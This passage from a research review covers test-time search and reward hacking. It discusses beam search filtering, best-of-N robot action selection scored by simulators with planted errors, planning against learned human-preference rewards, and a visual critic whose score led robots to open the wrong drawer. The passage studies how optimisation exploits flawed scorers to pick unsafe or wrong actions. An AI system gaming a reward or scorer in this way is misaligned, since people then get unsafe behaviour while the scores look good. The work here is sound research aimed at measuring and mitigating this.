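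| Beam width | No filter | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 31.8 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 37.4 | 30.2 |
| 8 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 36.4 | 30.0 |

*Percentage of correct answers.*

At a beam width of 2, beam search with the best filter solved eight more problems out of 500 than unfiltered beam search, with 13% fewer draws. Best-of-N solved 33.2% with a similar budget. The gains from filtering are small, and the researchers chose the best γ using the same problems on which they report results. Widening the beam from 2 to 8 helped far more than filtering, but it generally takes more draws, and most of the benefit disappeared with a strict filter.

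### Three different assumptions about error

The empty translations show how much the three theories differ. Their scores were too high because of a shared bias towards short sentences, which violates the assumption of independent noise made by Dalal and colleagues. The theory of He and colleagues rules the case out because it requires the correct translation to be more likely than every alternative. Backtracking could handle it if an exact final check rejected empty translations, because the walk would then never return one. Wei and colleagues similarly find tree search most effective where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming.

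A letter to the landlord has no such check, and a final reward model may give a higher score to a letter that cites an invented regulation. Backtracking would then reproduce that preference. A filter can exclude the invention if it begins with a token the base model rarely generates. With a fixed threshold of 1% and 1,000 draws, a token with a probability of one in 10,000 almost never passes, however highly the reward model would have scored the finished letter. The filter also discards a correct but unusual argument that begins with an equally rare token.

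## Choosing robot actions with an imperfect simulator

Robots can also use best-of-N. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, proposes several short action sequences. A scorer rates them, and the robot carries out the highest-rated one. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) used a learned scorer to raise a robot model's success rate by 25 percentage points on unfamiliar real-world tasks and by 9 points in simulation. The paper also reports 59% less error when choosing among 10,000 sampled actions, but this figure assumes a perfect scorer that always picks the action closest to an expert's. On the simulated tasks, an earlier learned scorer made the same robot model less successful than it was without a scorer.

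Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured what happens when the scorer is a physics simulator with planted errors rather than a learned reward model. The simulator mispredicts what an action will do, whereas a faulty reward model misjudges how good the result is, but the two faults can have the same effect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one way of behaving scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. It proves that a wrong reward could produce any such reversal even in a correct simulator.

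### Sixty tasks and three planted errors

The tasks come from the simulated benchmark in *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In its four groups of tasks, a robot arm must grasp objects by a safe part, work with a simulated person, avoid obstacles on a table, or avoid a hand holding an object. Each group has five tasks at each of three levels, for 60 cases in total. Level L0 is the most familiar, L1 changes positions or adds movement, and L2 adds something new, such as unfamiliar obstacles or reworded instructions.

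Khattar and colleagues ran every case ten times for each scorer and each N, using a fixed robot policy called π0.5:

1. The policy proposes N action sequences, where N is 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75.
2. The scorer simulates five control steps of each sequence and adds half a safety score to half a progress score.
3. The robot carries out the five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and the process starts again from the new situation.

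An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so it can contain up to 40 selections, and small faults can compound across them as they do in beam search. The safety score is minus the number of predicted violations divided by five, with a minimum of −1. The progress score rewards the robot for approaching, grasping and lifting the right object and moving it to its goal.

One planted error, output noise, adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. This is large, since moving the gripper 8 cm closer to an object earns the full score for approaching it. The other two errors make the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. All three errors affect only the scoring. An unaltered simulator carries out the chosen actions and rescores them to give a clean score. Even the clean score is perfect only for the next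 five steps, because it doesn't account for what happens afterwards.

### More search helped on average

Increasing N from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion (finishing the task without any violation) from 43.8% to 47.0% with the three imperfect scorers pooled, and to 49.8% with a perfect scorer.

| Scorer | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
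| Perfect, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Arm too weak, N = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong, N = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Output noise, N = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Three imperfect scorers pooled, N = 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The planted errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible gain in safety. The differences between the individual scorers are less certain, because each percentage is based on 600 episodes and has a standard error of up to two points.

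Wide search with a faulty simulator helped less than it could have, but it was not worse than no search. There was also little to gain from going beyond a small N, since the perfect scorer already reached about 50% with five candidates.

Under output noise, the winning sequences at N = 75 had a mean predicted score of 0.190 and a mean clean score of 0.020. For the other two errors, the gap between predicted and clean scores was 0.005 to 0.006. Khattar and colleagues warn against comparing these gaps directly, because scores vary much more under output noise. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of scores among candidates gives about 1.5 for output noise and 0.25 for the other two errors, so output noise still caused far more overestimation.

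### Cases where the gain reversed

In some tasks, performance did fall as N grew. Khattar and colleagues chose the following examples after seeing the results, to show this decline.

| Tasks and planted error | N | Episodes per N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a person, L2, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 50 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, L0, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
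| Handing over a soda can, output noise | 5 → 75 | 10 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 10 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Placing a frying pan, output noise | 5 → 75 | 10 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The samples are small, and the fall from 82% to 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. With 18 repetitions per task, safe completion in this group fell from 77% to 64%, which makes a real decline more likely, but the decline in the obstacle group became weaker. The soda result is a fall from five successes in ten episodes to one in ten. If those six successes were split at random between the two sets of episodes, a fall at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The study has 180 combinations of task and planted error, so a few such falls would probably appear even if N made no difference.

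In the two groups with an over-responsive arm, the predicted score fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so they also lack the usual sign of over-optimisation. Extra candidates can't lower the highest score in a given situation, so the robot must have ended up in different situations at N = 75. Averages over different situations can't show how selection changed the score in any one of them.

The evidence is clearer in the frying pan task, where the predicted score of the selected actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while their clean score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Selecting actions with a perfect scorer completed this task every time. But the imperfect scorer was nearly useless from the start, so these results don't show an early gain followed by a loss.

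The banana task shows why completion alone is a poor measure. The robot placed the banana in every episode at both values of N, but the share of episodes with a violation doubled.

### Violations that the scorer accepts and violations that it misses

An unsafe action can get the highest score in two ways. One is an accepted unsafe choice, where the scorer predicts the violation but the expected progress outweighs the penalty. A new grasp adds 0.2 to the total score and a single predicted violation subtracts 0.1, so a grasp with one violation scores higher than doing nothing. (The paper's text gives each violation a safety score of −1, but its formula gives −0.2.) Even a perfect scorer can make such choices. Changing the weights or filtering out every candidate with a predicted violation can prevent them.

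In a missed unsafe choice, the scorer predicts no violation, but the action causes one in the unaltered simulator. A filter based on the same predictions lets the action through and doesn't change which action wins. All candidates that pass the filter have a safety score of zero, so if one of them already had the highest total, it also has the highest progress score among them.

Khattar and colleagues counted missed choices in the 40 cases at levels L0 and L1. For output noise, they took the situations from episodes with 75 candidates, applied the filter to the first N candidates and picked the one with the best progress score. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

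Part of this rise may come from the counting rule. With five candidates, the filter rejected every candidate in 268 situations, and the researchers excluded these from the count. With 75 candidates, at least one candidate always passed. If the 268 situations were unusually dangerous, they could account for many of the 66 additional missed choices.

The counts for the other two errors don't have this problem, because they come from ordinary selection without the filter. As N grew, missed choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong, although the number of selections barely changed. Episodes with at least two missed choices also became more common for all three errors.

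These increases are well below the worst case. If a rare unsafe action were chosen whenever it was among the candidates, it would be chosen almost fifteen times as often with 75 candidates as with 5. Missed choices under output noise less than doubled, so dangerous actions that looked safe often lost to other candidates.

### What softer selection and new weights gained

At N = 75, Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-N with four values of β. They first divided the scores by their typical spread. The best results were

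- arm too weak, β = 16: safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%
- arm too strong, β = 8: safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2%, and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%
- output noise, β = 2: safe completion rose from 44.5% to 45.8%, and violations fell from 9.8% to 8.2%

The first two results are better than the 49.8% that the perfect scorer achieved with a hard choice, so softening can't have worked only by limiting the planted errors. Some randomness may help a robot whose scorer looks just five steps ahead, or the difference may be chance, especially as the researchers picked each β on the same episodes they report. Trying soft selection with the perfect scorer would help separate these explanations. The researchers also kept N at 75, so we can't tell whether a smaller N with a hard choice would have done as well.

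They also adapted Wang and colleagues' calibration method to find new weights for safety and progress. The method needs the clean score of every candidate in a set of saved situations, which a developer could get only from an accurate simulator. For the tasks with a person at L2 and an over-responsive arm, soft selection under the original weights completed 34 of 50 episodes safely at N = 75, and the new weights raised this to 43.

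The results over all evaluated cases were much less encouraging.

| Planted error | Safe completion, original → new weights | Violations, original → new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output noise | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

*Both columns use soft selection with N = 75. The last two rows leave out the three cases that supplied the data for fitting.*

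Under output noise, the fitted safety weight was zero, so the robot ignored predicted violations. The noise had probably made those predictions almost uninformative. For the under-responsive arm, the new weights also made selection three to four times less sharp, because the researchers did not apply the same rescaling as before. The loss in that row may therefore come from the weaker selection, the new balance between safety and progress, or both.

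### Planning with a reward learned from people

Developers often lack an accurate simulator of a robot's surroundings, so they also use learned scorers. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and found that as scores become easier to obtain and more frequent, a high score becomes less informative about the task.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reversed the setup of Khattar and colleagues. Its main experiments used an exact simulator and a reward learned from comparisons, so any loss relative to planning with the exact reward came from the learned reward. The planner starts from a policy that copies demonstrations. At each step, it makes 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan for the next 20 steps and scores them. It then averages the plans, using the same exponential weights as soft best-of-N, and carries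 out the first action of the result. Sharper weights favour the highest-scoring plans more strongly, which makes the planner optimise the score harder.

The largest drop in true reward came with very accurate labels. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm at a drawer, without seeing the true rewards. Where the labeller had a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the resulting reward models predicted held-out choices with 97% accuracy. The copied policy opened the drawer in every run and earned a total true reward of 898. Hard search with the learned reward left the drawer shut in all 20 runs and reduced the total by 76%, to 216. The same search with the exact reward earned 1,090.

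The 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart seem to explain this. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 random pairs, but when they dropped the 55 close ones, it never opened the drawer. The planner chooses among variations of a single plan, so it depends on close comparisons.

Ordinary accuracy tests therefore did not reveal the problem. A reward model trained on 500 artificial labels had 88% accuracy on held-out pairs, yet its scores correlated only 0.07 with true reward among the planner's own proposals. That correlation determines whether search can be trusted. The earlier Cauchy-Schwarz argument also applies to the planner. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, they could account for any gain in score, so no selection rule can guarantee a gain in true reward.

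Bakshi and Bose turned this into a test. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the share that the reward model orders correctly sets how hard the planner searches. With an exact ranking, this prevented the collapse, but the planner earned only 86% to 94% of the copied policy's reward on the drawer task and a plate-sliding task. Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more. With half of 500 labels used this way and a penalty for disagreement among five reward models, hard search earned 975 on the drawer task.

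They also tested plain best-of-N on noisy copies of the policy's action. With 500 labelled pairs, the best of 16 scored 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for a single noisy copy. Khattar and colleagues cite this result. With 2,000 pairs, however, best-of-N beat a single noisy copy at every N. The planner still failed at sliding the plate with 2,000 labels, but search helped on the window-opening task with every amount of data.

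### A visual critic that rewards opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) studied Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and an instruction. The experiments mostly trained the robot policy against this score instead of selecting among candidates. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also added 10.9 points to the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and hardly changed the rate of upper-drawer failures.

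Khattar and colleagues attribute this to Robometer scoring some of these failures above real successes, but failures can become more common without scoring higher than successes. Exponential tilting with a small β multiplies the probability of an output with score s by about 1 + β(s − mean score), so any kind of outcome that scores above the overall mean on average becomes more common. Before training, attempts that opened the wrong drawer had a mean score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall mean of 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common after training, replacing attempts that achieved nothing.

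Stronger optimisation could also reduce success. In one experiment, the researchers left the policy unchanged and trained a selector to choose which of 24 fixed random inputs to give it, a setup closer to choosing among candidates. Successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

The main effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials for each kind of training, policies trained on Robometer's score opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on true completion.

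Luo and colleagues removed most of the effect by changing the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones. Wrong-drawer attempts then scored below average, and on the physical robot the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, with about the same success rate as before. The method needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator that can reset the objects, and it corrects only scores that were raised by moving things the robot was not asked to move.
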